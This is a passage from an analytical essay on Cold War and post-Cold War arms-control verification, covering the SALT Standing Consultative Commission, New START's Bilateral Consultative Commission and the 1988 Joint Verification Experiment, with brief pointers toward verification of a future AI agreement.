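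*Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (1978) used the same words as the other commissioner's statement throughout. This fixed the weakness of 1972, when one side had explained the term and the other had not accepted the explanation. Both commissioners declared their explanations part of the agreement and put them into effect that day. The official history that Congress received the next year referred only to "useful discussions" of certain treaty provisions.

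The same sessions resolved a similar problem with test ranges. In 1972 the Americans had given the Soviets a list of both countries' ABM test ranges, which the Soviets neither confirmed nor denied. In October 1975 a new ABM radar appeared on the Kamchatka peninsula, which was not on the list. The Soviets eventually confirmed in the SCC that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, were their only ABM test ranges.

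Air defence radars at Sary Shagan later worried the Americans again, and the commissioners tightened the rule. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), signed on 6 June, neither country would launch a strategic missile towards an ABM range, or an interceptor from it, while air defence components there were operating. A country could switch on its air defences during a launch only if a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared unexpectedly, and it then had to notify the other within thirty days and describe what had happened. The delegations also signed an understanding on the 1971 agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

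The 1978 definition was well drafted, but it was less successful at settling the argument in Washington. In February 1990 the US government's compliance report still charged that the Soviet Union had probably violated the ban on ABM-mode testing. The report acknowledged that there were no known violations of the 1978 definition and based the charge on the American statement of 1972.

### Should the limit be a number?

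Graybeal used this phrase to explain to the senators why a treaty should sometimes stay vague. He accepted that clear, mutually agreed definitions were essential. But he said that putting exact figures on an ABM-mode test could "invite the other side to design around the limitations". If a treaty banned tests against targets faster than 4 kilometres per second, for instance, engineers could test at 3.9, and the other government would have no grounds to object. General language left that government free to challenge anything that looked suspicious.

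Graybeal made the same argument about telemetry. The agreements banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, and he was glad nobody had defined such concealment precisely. A list of the missile signals the United States needed would have shown the Soviets what American intelligence was listening to.

Two other cases from the same years suggest that precise wording is better. In 1972 the Americans wanted to stop the Soviets from replacing light land-based missiles with heavy ones, but the two sides could not agree on what "heavy" meant. On the last day of the talks the Americans announced that they would count any missile significantly larger in volume than the largest existing light one as heavy. The Soviets made clear that they disagreed, and then deployed the SS-19, which was a good deal larger. When the United States complained in 1975, it could only say that the missile was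 inconsistent with the American statement of 1972. The State Department conceded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. The vague wording let Washington raise a challenge, as Graybeal said it would, but the challenge had no force. The SALT II negotiators finally defined "heavy" by a missile's weight at launch and the weight it could throw towards a target.

The second case involved the four-month deadline for dismantling land-based launchers. In early 1976 the Soviets fell behind on 41 of them. They admitted it before the Americans brought it up, gave a date for catching up, and accepted a demand that no more replacement submarines start sea trials until they had. Graybeal called it the only clear violation he knew of. Nobody needed to argue about Soviet intentions, because the SCC had already agreed on what had to be done and by when.

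I think Graybeal would have said these cases fit his view, because a deadline for scrapping a launcher directly measures what the parties want.

A speed limit on tests only indirectly limits what a defence could do in a war, so engineers could design a system that complies in tests but is capable of more in combat.

### The speed limits of 1997

The United States and Russia did try to agree on numerical limits in the 1990s. Iraq's missile attacks in the 1991 Gulf War had made Washington want theatre missile defences, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. The ABM Treaty allowed these as long as they could not counter strategic missiles, but it did not state how fast or long-ranged a missile had to be to count as strategic. In late 1993 the Clinton administration asked the SCC to set that threshold.

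The Americans wanted to judge a system only by the targets it had faced in tests. The Russians also wanted to limit the interceptors, because a fast interceptor can defend a larger area and might threaten strategic missiles regardless of its test record. The two agreed statements of 26 September 1997 used three figures.

| Quantity | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | 3 km per second | How far the defence can reach in the time available |
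| Target speed in tests | 5 km per second | How fast a missile the defence has practised against |
| Target range in tests | 3,500 km | How far that practice missile can fly |

A land-, sea- or air-based system with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres per second complied with the treaty if its builders kept to both target limits. Systems with faster interceptors had to keep to the same limits, but even then each government would have to judge whether its own system complied. The parties also banned space-based interceptors for theatre defence.

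The two target figures describe nearly the same missile. If *d* is the distance flown, *R* the Earth's radius and *g* the acceleration of gravity, the lowest launch speed that will cover the distance is roughly

v = √(2gR × s / (1 + s)), where s = sin(d / 2R)

This calculation ignores air resistance and the Earth's rotation. It gives about 5.2 kilometres per second for a range of 3,500 kilometres and about 7.2 for an intercontinental flight of 10,000 kilometres, so the negotiators had put the line well below intercontinental speeds. The speed and range figures were both still useful, because a missile fired steeply upwards can come down fast after covering little ground.

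Graybeal's objection applies to the target limits, because a country could still build a radar and interceptor that exceeded them and test the system only up to the limits. But without numerical limits, each government would have kept deciding for itself which of its new systems the treaty allowed, and the other would have had no agreed standard for disputing those decisions.

The SCC finished the text on slower interceptors in June 1996, but Russia would not sign it until the two sides had also dealt with faster ones. Clinton and Yeltsin settled the main terms at Helsinki in March 1997, and the commission turned them into treaty language by August.

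The agreements never took effect because Clinton never sent them to the Senate, where the Republican majority was hostile. Opponents objected to limits on interceptors more than to the target figures. Congress had adopted the same 5 kilometres per second and 3,500 kilometres in the defence authorisation act for 1996. Many opponents wanted a national missile defence, which the ABM Treaty ruled out. They also disliked a companion memorandum that would have made Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine parties alongside Russia, since more parties would make the treaty harder to amend. Russia approved the package in 2000 and made the START II arms reduction treaty depend on American approval of it. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

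### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In the Krasnoyarsk case, experts had little to define. In 1983 American intelligence found a large phased-array radar under construction in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that they would be poorly placed to direct a nationwide defence. The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted anywhere. But its design matched that of their other early-warning radars, and it filled a gap in their coverage.

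The United States raised the matter in the SCC that autumn and demanded that the Soviets dismantle the radar. The Soviets attached conditions to every offer. In 1985 they proposed to stop construction if the United States gave up new early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1988 they offered to remove the equipment if the United States accepted a stricter reading of the treaty for American missile defence research. Graybeal had warned in 1979 against tying one compliance issue to another, arguing that each should be judged on its merits.

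By the 1988 treaty review, neither side was leaving the experts much to do. Washington instructed its delegation to declare that Soviet violations called the treaty's viability into question, accept no new constraints, and keep the conference to a week if possible, according to the instructions printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*. In a statement of 1 September, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1988), the Soviet delegation complained that Washington had reduced the whole review to its demand about Krasnoyarsk.

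Ministers settled the dispute a year later. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and the next month he told the Soviet parliament that it violated the treaty. The radar's location and orientation had been known for six years, but the Soviet leadership had not been willing to admit the breach until then.

### Did complaints disappear in the SCC?

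Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, wrote in 1985 that the SCC had failed to resolve any significant compliance issue. He called it an "Orwellian memory-hole" into which American concerns had vanished. Senator Gordon Humphrey had made a similar charge about Soviet silos that looked like missile launchers. He said that the silos first appeared in 1970 and that the United States did not settle the question until 1977, when it simply accepted the Soviet explanation that they were launch control posts.

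In *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, Everard answers that the Americans asked about the additional silos within three to six months of detecting them in early 1973. The commission then held only eight routine sessions in four years, and each side studied the other's replies between sessions. The Soviet explanation of the silos also turned out to be right, according to the State Department's 1979 report, which cites further intelligence as well as the Soviet account.

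The former commissioners had already defended the commission in 1979. Buchheim wrote to the Senate committee that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the activity or further information had removed the concern. Graybeal said the commission had cleared up sensitive questions without exposing intelligence sources. Buchheim and Caldwell later argued that the commission's job was to clarify doubtful behaviour before an agreement broke down.

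Their defence is sound for the SA-5 and the silos, but Buchheim overstated it by saying "every case". The Soviets kept deploying the SS-19, and new information did not settle the dispute over its size. That dispute ended because negotiators elsewhere wrote a new definition.

The Soviets also made complaints, which the image of a memory hole leaves out. Buchheim told the senators that about half the time spent on compliance went to American conduct, because the Soviets insisted on rough balance. Graybeal thought they had brought up 177 abandoned American launchers partly to maintain that balance. But he considered one of their complaints legitimate. During construction, the United States had placed large shelters over Minuteman missile silos, which hid the silos from satellites. The Americans cut the shelters' size by almost half and then, in May 1979, stopped using them.

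The SCC's privacy made all this hard to demonstrate. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out at the hearing that the public would sooner believe a specific charge than a general assurance that the SCC had dealt with it. Alexei Arbatov, a Soviet arms control specialist whom Everard quotes, valued the privacy because it kept technical details from becoming political problems. That protection weakened during Reagan's first term. Everard found in *Arms Control Discourse* that the administration heavily played down the commission's role, while press allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion there harder.

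The administration still kept using the commission. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* quotes a passage in which Reagan cited "extensive exchanges" there on Soviet noncompliance. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, they set up a very similar body, the Special Verification Commission, to oversee the treaty.

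## What did the New START commission settle, and what defeated it?

The BCC, New START's commission, left a fuller public record than the SCC had. Its delegations met nineteen times between 2011 and 2021. They published eight numbered agreements, yearly decisions on missile test data, and a joint statement on how to label a launch tube. They never settled a Russian complaint about 97 American launch tubes and bombers.

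### What the commission published

The series of agreements began with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) and ended in October 2017.

| No. | Signed | What the delegations agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 February 2012 | How to demonstrate recordings of missile test data and the machines that play them |
| 2 | 7 February 2012 | Which part of a missile's flight the data must cover |
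| 3 | 21 September 2012 | A right to acquire the other side's playback machines |
| 4 | 21 September 2012 | How inspectors may seal the containers that hold their radiation detectors |
| 5 | 28 February 2014 | How to check the position of a cover on a Trident missile |
| 6 | 20 October 2015 | A new deadline for the yearly discussion of test data |
| 7 | 11 April 2017 | Which American radiation detectors are allowed, and how both sides control access to them |
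| 8 | 24 October 2017 | New reporting dates for 2018 |

Agreement Number 5 shows how detailed the commission's agreements could be. When Russian inspectors came to count the warheads on a Trident II, the American submarine missile, they saw its front section under a cover. The agreement let them confirm that the Americans had fitted the cover the same way as at a demonstration Russia had seen in Kings Bay, Georgia, presumably because a cover in a different position could hide something. The Americans measured twice from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor while the inspectors watched. The inspectors read off the results and averaged them. The average had to be within 3 centimetres of a benchmark, which was 23 centimetres for one type of cover and 24 for the other.

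The rules on radiation detectors dealt with the opposite worry, that an inspector's instrument might pick up too much. Inspectors could bring neutron detectors, but under Agreement Number 7 they had to take home any that proved able to measure other kinds of radiation. Each side could put its own seals on the carrying cases. Agreement Number 4 required the equipment for checking seals to be commercially available in both countries, so the inspected side could buy the same model and study it.

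In the last three agreements, the delegations made modest changes to the Protocol itself. For example, Agreement Number 8 split a reporting period so that each country would report its forces as they stood on 5 February 2018, when the treaty's limits took effect. The regular period would have run until the end of that month.

Very little is public about who did this work, and none of these texts mentions a working group. The U.S. State Department's *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013) has two sentences on the substance of a two-week session, one of which reports that the sides "continued to discuss practical issues". The accompanying photograph shows the two heads of delegation, John Ordway and Vladimir Leontyev, signing a decision. No minutes like those of 1974 have been released to show who proposed the 3-centimetre tolerance or what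 the other side wanted instead. The governments were more open about a separate channel, their strategic stability dialogue. Saalman, in *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control*, reports that it set up two expert working groups in 2021, and gives the subject of each.

### Exchanging missile test data

New START provided for the two countries to exchange telemetry on equal numbers of launches, up to five a year each. Early each year the BCC decided how many of the previous year's launches to cover.

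A telemetry recording is useless to anyone who cannot play and decode it. A ground station receives the missile's signal, converts it and records it. The other country then has to work back from the recording to the data in the form they had on board. The treaty therefore required each side to demonstrate its recordings and its playback machines. Both had done so once by February 2012, when Agreement Number 1 set the procedure for later demonstrations:

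- The providing side described how it turned the signal into a recording, including the modulation (how the radio wave carries the data) and the encoding.
- It showed each type of tape or other recording medium that it planned to hand over. The recording could be real telemetry or a sample with the same characteristics, so nobody had to give away an extra launch to show that a machine worked.
- It ran the playback machine with a display or indicator that let the visitors see it working properly.
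- It answered questions about playback and supplied sample summaries and notes for interpreting the data.
- The visitors took the recordings and the notes home with them.

The demonstration had to let the visitors understand the full set of equipment and what they would need to play the samples themselves. Any remaining questions went back to the BCC. Seven months later, Agreement Number 3 listed the machines each side could acquire. The Russian machine came from an engineering centre at a St Petersburg university, and the American one from a company in Silver Spring, Maryland. The list included the American machine's keyboard, mouse and two interface cables.

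Agreement Number 2 settled how much of the flight a recording had to cover. The recording began when the first-stage motor ignited and normally ended with the command to separate the final stage from the dispensing mechanism, which carries the warheads onwards and releases them. If the missile went out of control before that, the recording ran for one more second, or until the signal was lost along with control. The providing side also had to explain where in the data to find the separation command, so that the receiving side could check that the recording had not stopped early.

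This end point came before the release of the warheads, so the other side got the data on how the missile's stages performed but not on what the dispensing mechanism did afterwards.

### One launch a year

The commissioners decided in February 2012 to exchange telemetry on one launch each from 2011. They made the same choice every year through 2019, when the published series of the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* ends. That comes to eight launches per country, when the treaty would have allowed forty. Although the commissioners never changed the number in those years, a yearly decision makes it easy to do so without reopening a treaty, which might suit an AI agreement.

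The Daily Signal, a site associated with the conservative Heritage Foundation, attacked the first decision in the week the commissioners made it. It called one launch a bad precedent. It expected Moscow to supply data on ageing missiles while encrypting data from tests of new ones, which would reduce American knowledge of Russian missiles. It also argued that telemetry helps analysts work out how many warheads a missile could carry, and therefore how quickly Russia could expand its force if it broke out of the treaty.

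The treaty's defenders answered that telemetry was no longer needed for the same purpose as it had been under START. In slides on verification, the U.S. State Department said its purpose was to "enhance transparency and supplement verification provisions". New START's warhead limit applied to the warheads actually on the missiles, and inspectors could check these by choosing one missile at a base and counting its warheads, on up to ten inspections a year. Earlier rules had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Russian negotiators had gone further and seen no value in a broad exchange, since it did not verify any specific provision, according to the PIR Center (2021), a Moscow research institute. The American side had at first asked for unlimited exchange.

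The defenders were right about the warhead limit, but their answer does not address breakout. An inspector who counts four warheads on a missile does not learn whether it could carry eight. The Daily Signal's forecast about precedent also proved correct. The published decisions give only the number of launches and the period. They do not identify the missiles, so readers cannot tell from them whether Russia handed over data on old types.

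### A sign on a cone

Each missile had a unique identifier, a code linking it to an entry in the shared database. Before inspectors viewed the warheads on a submarine missile, the inspected side had to copy the missile's identifier "directly on" its launcher. On a submarine, the launcher is a tube inside the hull, and only its hatch is accessible from the deck, so it was unclear where the copy should go.

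The delegations discussed it at the sixth session. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements* (2013), dated 21 November, records their "mutual understanding" that the inspected side could satisfy the requirement by putting the identifier on a sign attached to a stand or a cone next to the hatch. "Next to" is not literally "directly on", but the delegations did not amend the text or make this one of their numbered agreements.

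They gave no reasons, though it is fairly easy to see why inspectors could accept it. The inspectors needed to know which missile in the database was in the tube in front of them. They could not read the code on the missile while it was in its tube, so they had to rely on a copy, and a copy beside the right hatch gave them the same information as one on the hatch.

But a sign is easier to move than a painted number. Crews sometimes put up a temporary structure over the tube to prepare the front section and show it to inspectors. An inspector inside could lose sight of a sign on the deck and have to trust that this was still the same tube. The delegations therefore required the identifier to be visible inside the structure as well, so that inspectors could see the code and the warheads in the same place.

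The solution required neither side to give up anything it cared about. Russia lost no information, and the United States did not have to change a submarine.

### The converted tubes and bombers

New START limited each country to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not. A country could remove one from the count by converting it so that it could no longer use nuclear arms or, for a launch tube, ballistic missiles. In April 2014 the Pentagon announced that it would convert 56 Trident launch tubes, four on each of fourteen submarines, according to NTI. The air force also converted 41 B-52H bombers, leaving 46 able to carry nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*. These conversions helped the United States reach the limit of 800.

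When the limits took effect in February 2018, Russia announced that it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were incapable of nuclear use. It also complained that the Americans had left out four silos by renaming them "training silos", a category the treaty did not contain. By Russia's reckoning the American total was

800 + 56 + 41 + 4 = 901.

Accounts differ even on what the Americans did to the tubes. Pavel Podvig, in a post on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), understood that the navy had removed the gas generators that eject the missile and bolted the covers shut. Semenov (2021), in *Strategic Offensive Arms Control*, writes that the generators stayed in place and that a crew could restore a tube in a few hours. Vaddi and Acton (2020), in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, help explain the disagreement. The Americans removed components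 and fixed a steel closure over each tube. Russian inspectors on deck could see the closure, but the Americans would not let them verify that the components were gone.

The Protocol supported both sides to some extent. It let a country choose among several ways to convert a submarine launcher, including reducing the tube's height or diameter until the country's smallest submarine missile would no longer fit, or removing the gas generator, as the Americans had done. But it also required the country to carry out the conversion so "that the other Party can confirm the results". If the method was ambiguous, the owner had to demonstrate it, though the text did not require the demonstration to convince the other party.

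Podvig first concluded that Russia probably had a point, but after finding the list of methods he decided that the point was weaker than he had thought. The United States argued that New START did not require irreversible conversions and that Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes stayed disabled. The first claim is right, but the second is less persuasive if inspectors cannot see what disables a tube.

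The 1974 procedures required that restoring a launcher take about as long as building a new one. In Podvig's reading, New START had no standard beyond the other side's ability to confirm the conversion. As he understood it, the negotiators left out more specific procedures partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion under START.

The bombers were harder. The US Air Force cut the circuits that arm nuclear weapons and removed the switches that prepare them for arming, but kept the attachment points because conventional weapons use them too. Russia replied that it could not verify that the converted bombers were unable to launch nuclear cruise missiles, and asked the United States to keep them at bases with no nuclear facilities. The treaty did not require this, and the United States refused. Vaddi and Acton read the request as a tacit admission that the problem had no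 technical solution. But the request had a precedent, since Russia had accepted the B-1B, another American bomber, as non-nuclear partly because the air force based it separately.

The smallest part of the dispute was over training silos. The treaty counted any "full-scale" silo launcher used for training, and the Americans said theirs were not full-scale because they were replicas that could not launch a missile. Podvig largely agreed, but noted that the United States had reported the same silos as training launchers under START and should show what had changed. He thought a visit would settle the question, and one of the bases had once offered the public a tour of its training silo.

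### Why the sessions did not settle it

Russia had already accepted one remedy for the tubes. The United States had earlier converted four submarines of the same class to carry cruise missiles, making all their launch tubes shorter and narrower, and Russia acknowledged that these tubes could no longer launch a ballistic missile. Vaddi and Acton proposed making this method the standard in a later treaty, with inspectors allowed to look into the tube from the deck. They thought the United States had acted in good faith when it chose the method Russia objected to, but that it would probably have raised the same objection in Russia's position.

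The remedy meant converting the 56 tubes again. Adding the tubes and bombers back to the count would have required far more from the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a critic of the treaty, warned that meeting the Russian demands would mean giving up several Trident submarines and most of the nuclear bomber force, or making a comparable cut in land-based missiles. That estimate is about right, since 56 tubes are nearly three submarines' worth, at twenty working tubes each, and 41 bombers are well over half of the 66 that could still carry nuclear weapons. No American expert in Geneva could have conceded that, and because the commission worked by agreement, it could not rule against the United States.

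In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement recording their differences, but did not issue one. Later they made progress on the tubes. The U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) reports a "mutual understanding" on extra voluntary measures, and adds that Russia had publicly acknowledged the American effort. The understanding did not cover the bombers. The department did not describe the measures or say when the two sides agreed on them. Russia was meant to use them during inspections, which both countries stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Unless the understanding came before that, Russian inspectors never had a chance to try it.

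The complaint also became more or less important as relations changed, although the tubes and bombers did not change. In the spring of 2018 a senior Russian official said that Moscow would discuss extending the treaty only once the United States returned to full compliance. Russia then offered an extension without conditions, and the two countries agreed on one in early 2021 without resolving the complaint. In May 2021 the Russian foreign ministry repeated the figures of 56 and 41. In February 2023 it cited the conversions when it accused the United States of a "material breach".

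This suggests that the conversions alone would not have brought down the treaty. The delegations had kept the complaint tolerable to both governments, and they had apparently come close to resolving the issue of the tubes.

### What stopped when the meetings stopped

The BCC was supposed to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. It held its sixteenth session in October 2018 and only three more after that, the last in 2021. The two sides planned another for late November 2022 in Cairo to discuss restarting inspections, which Russia had refused that August. Russia called it off at the last minute. Russian officials said the order came from the highest political level, according to *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023). The foreign ministry's spokeswoman blamed the "extremely negative situation in Russian-American relations", according to *The United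 States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (American Journal of International Law, 2023). The State Department said that every topic Russia had asked for was on the agenda.

From then on, Russian experts had no concessions to offer. On 8 February 2023 the foreign ministry ruled out any concession on compliance until Washington changed its "hostile policy", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. The United States proposed an emergency session of the BCC in March, and Russia promptly refused.

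The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, covering 2024, records that Russia had stopped sending its half-yearly data and its notifications, and that the United States withheld its own in return. Because the BCC did not meet, it could not set the number of launches for which the countries would share telemetry, so they exchanged none. Russia had last declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Without fresh data or inspections, American officials could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit. They were confident there was no large violation, but thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. According to the report, even inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact figure.

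One technical exchange survived Russia's suspension of New START. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) noted that Russia had promised to keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a 1988 agreement, which the suspension did not affect because it was separate from the treaty.

The BCC's own agreements had no such protection. The delegations had written seven of the eight to last only as long as the treaty, and the eighth had ended with the 2018 reports. The procedures for playback machines, detector seals and Trident covers expired with New START on 5 February 2026. When the treaty expired, the Russian foreign ministry declared that neither country was bound by any obligation under it, TASS reported.

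## How have rival experts agreed on a way of measuring?

When Russian and American officials demonstrated their telemetry playback machines to each other, nobody disputed what a working machine should produce. Agreement is harder when two governments measure the same thing, get different answers, and each trust their own instrument. The United States and the Soviet Union had such a dispute in the 1980s over the size of underground nuclear explosions. No wording could settle it, so in 1988 they measured two explosions together in the Joint Verification Experiment. Negotiators in separate talks on nuclear testing, not the SCC, arranged the experiment.

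### Measuring an explosion from another continent

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, limited underground tests to a yield (energy release) of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit had little to do with what anyone could measure. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), Nixon arrived in Moscow proposing 100 kilotons, and Kissinger raised the figure after hearing overnight that the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Both authors supported a complete test ban, and their organisations had helped set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so their account favours seismology.

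Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. They first work out a magnitude from the P waves, which are usually the first to arrive, and average it over many stations:

m = log(A / T) + C

Here *A* is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, *T* is the length of one wave cycle, and *C* corrects for distance. They then convert the magnitude into a yield *q*, using a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

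m = a + b log q + bias correction

The last term caused the trouble. The Americans had fitted their formula to their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same explosion looks bigger there. American scientists had known about the problem since the mid-1960s. Measured with the Nevada formula, an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965 appeared to be 300 kilotons.

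Sykes (1991) reports in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* that explosions of the same yield in the same type of rock have magnitudes 0.3 to 0.4 higher at the main Soviet sites than in Nevada. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, an analyst who left out the correction would overstate a Soviet yield by a factor of about 2.4 to 3.2 (10^(0.3/0.79) to 10^(0.4/0.79), using the slope that Sykes found, *b* = 0.79). A legal test of 100 kilotons would appear to be 240 to 320 kilotons, a gross violation.

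### Half a correction

The two countries began observing the limit in 1976, and the US Air Force's monitoring centre soon reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The smaller correction made legal tests near the limit more likely to look illegal.

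From 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine attribute the accusations to a correction for bias that was too small. They write that with the best estimate of the bias, a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would explain.

The 1974 protocol required each side to disclose the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the two sides did not have to exchange this data until the treaty was ratified. Some senators hesitated to approve it because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough, so the data that might have reassured them did not arrive until June 1988.

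Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. The government put it at a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in forty of being estimated at 150 or below, and about the same chance of being estimated above 600. A government planning to cheat could not count on its tests being underestimated.

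Seismologists could also reduce the random error by combining several kinds of seismic wave. If *Z* methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, and their errors are independent, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z)

Two methods with a factor of 2 give 1.6, and three give 1.5.

### A cable beside the bomb

Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. A crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowers an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave from the explosion spreads, it crushes and shortens the cable, and a recorder on the surface tracks the shortening over a few milliseconds. Analysts work out the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

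A White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) described CORRTEX as a direct measurement and the most accurate technique available. Based on four trials in Nevada, the administration claimed it was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The claim applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock where the Americans had already tested, a condition officials often left out in public.

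Van der Vink and Paine object to calling CORRTEX a "direct" measurement, since both it and seismology infer the yield from how the ground moved. CORRTEX also needed a good deal of local knowledge. Near the treaty limit, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the CORRTEX cable changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons. In one 62-kiloton American test in granite, the readings over 4.5 milliseconds gave yields from 45 to 175 kilotons, averaging 110. Analysts got close to the right answer by using only part of the data, and they knew which part to use from earlier tests in similar conditions. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not do significantly better than well-calibrated seismology.

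The choice of instrument had political consequences too. Seismometers can detect a secret test, so good seismology made a complete test ban look more practical. The cable could not do this, because someone has to know where to drill the hole for it. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some people in the administration saw this limit as an advantage, since time spent on the cable helped hold off a ban. The Soviets preferred seismology but agreed to try the cable. A Soviet foreign ministry official later explained that they had not wanted to offend Washington while they sought cuts in strategic and conventional forces.

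### The two explosions

Reagan's and Gorbachev's governments agreed on the experiment at the Washington summit of December 1987. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both had to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. Each country let the other measure the yield on site, with instruments in the ground and with seismometers. Scientists from both sides attended each test to discuss the results.

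The preparations were detailed. An inventory at the National Archives lists papers that the Americans gave the Soviets on the accuracy of timing signals, along with a radar survey of the hole and material to familiarise them with the seismic equipment. It also lists a preliminary evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device", which was presumably needed because a cable so close to a bomb might pick up signals that revealed the bomb's design.

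Both governments kept the official results secret, so the on-site figures below come from press reports cited by Sykes and by van der Vink and Paine. The seismic figure for Semipalatinsk comes from *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990), which reports recordings of the test from four stations within 750 kilometres.

| Measurement | Nevada, August | Semipalatinsk, September |
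|---|---|---|
| American, on site | 155 to 163 kilotons | 115 kilotons |
| Soviet, on site | – | 122 kilotons |
| Seismic | 140 kilotons (Soviet, from a distance) | 118 kilotons |

The three figures for Semipalatinsk are within about 6 per cent of each other. In Nevada, the instrument that Washington preferred gave a reading of 163 kilotons, which was above the limit, and TASS reported this. The American ambassador to the talks, C. Paul Robinson, said the yield was clearly below the threshold. He may well have been right, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 that reading is consistent with a true yield of about 125 kilotons. But for years Washington had treated readings of this kind as evidence of Soviet violations.

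These figures show how closely the methods agreed, but not how accurate each one was, because the true yields remained classified. According to a deposition that van der Vink and Paine cite, a Soviet deputy foreign minister said in 1989 that his side had suggested publishing the data and the Americans had refused. Two explosions are also a small sample. Still, the reported figures are all within a factor of 1.3 of each other, which is what the Americans had promised for the cable and what the seismologists thought they could match.

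The two methods were also useful together. Sykes notes that a few cable measurements can calibrate a test site, which lets seismologists estimate the yields of other explosions there more accurately, including past ones. By averaging two kinds of seismic wave for 66 Soviet tests, Sykes got estimates with a typical uncertainty factor of 1.14 for yields above 10 kilotons. That factor measures consistency, and consistent estimates can still be wrong, but these also agreed with the yields that Soviet scientists had published in 1989 for some of their older tests.

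### What the 1990 protocol kept

The new protocol, signed in June 1990, included both methods, so neither government had to admit that its preferred one was worse. For tests planned above 50 kilotons, each side could take measurements in the ground at the other's test site and record the explosion at designated seismic stations on the other's territory. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September, sixteen years after Nixon signed the treaty.

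The protocol had little practical use. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, so the Americans never used their cable on a Soviet test under the treaty. The US government had already begun to soften its accusations in February 1990, when it stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit.

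### Trial runs in Geneva

A larger group of seismologists, the Group of Scientific Experts, had been working on a different problem: how countries could pool their data to detect nuclear tests anywhere. The forerunner of the Conference on Disarmament, the multilateral negotiating body in Geneva, had set it up in July 1976. The group had no treaty to implement or compliance to judge, and it spent much of its time on trial runs.

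A progress report from the Conference on Disarmament (1989) describes the preparations for the second big trial. Australia, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States each ran an experimental data centre, and these four centres would process data from 34 seismic stations offered by 21 countries. The coordinator first sent each centre the same three days of data from the 1984 trial and asked for a list of the seismic events in it. Since the input was identical, any differences would come from the centres' processing. By August 1989 the Swedes and Soviets had finished all three days, the Americans had finished one, and the Australians were still fixing their program.

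The members also swapped software. Canada distributed a program for detecting signals. The British found that it compared well with their own, but the Australians and Americans were less impressed. In the next stage, the members would exchange real data, but only on one day a week for the first seven weeks, after which the group would revise its instructions.

China, the United States and the Soviet Union all sent experts to the session, though China was not listed among the countries presenting their own research. The session is a modest precedent for Chinese and American specialists working on measurement in the same room without a treaty between their governments.

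### Joint tests of AI models

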